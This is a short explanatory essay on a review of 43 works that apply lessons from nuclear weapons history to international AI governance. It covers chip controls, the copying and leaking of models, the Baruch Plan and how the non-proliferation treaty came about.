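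People who propose international controls on AI often appeal to the history of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history. Both technologies have civilian and military uses and might cause enormous harm. But AI has far more uses than a bomb, private companies lead its development, and people disagree about its dangers. Inspectors can look for uranium and plutonium, but a trained model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy.

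Several proposals therefore focus on advanced chips, which are physical objects made by a few companies. This is a sensible adaptation, but chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them, and controlling chips can't undo the release of a model.

Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show what is unlikely to work. Toby Ord, one of the writers in the review, draws such a lesson from the Soviet spies who penetrated the Manhattan Project. A company may plan to develop powerful AI first and then use its lead to work on safety. If similar leaks let competitors stay close behind, it may have very little time to do so. This is a strong objection to that plan, though wartime espionage is only one case.

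Governments sometimes consider drastic proposals. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to another study in Hatz's review, by Boudreaux and colleagues, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading further. That treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first bombs. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like and see a benefit in restraint.
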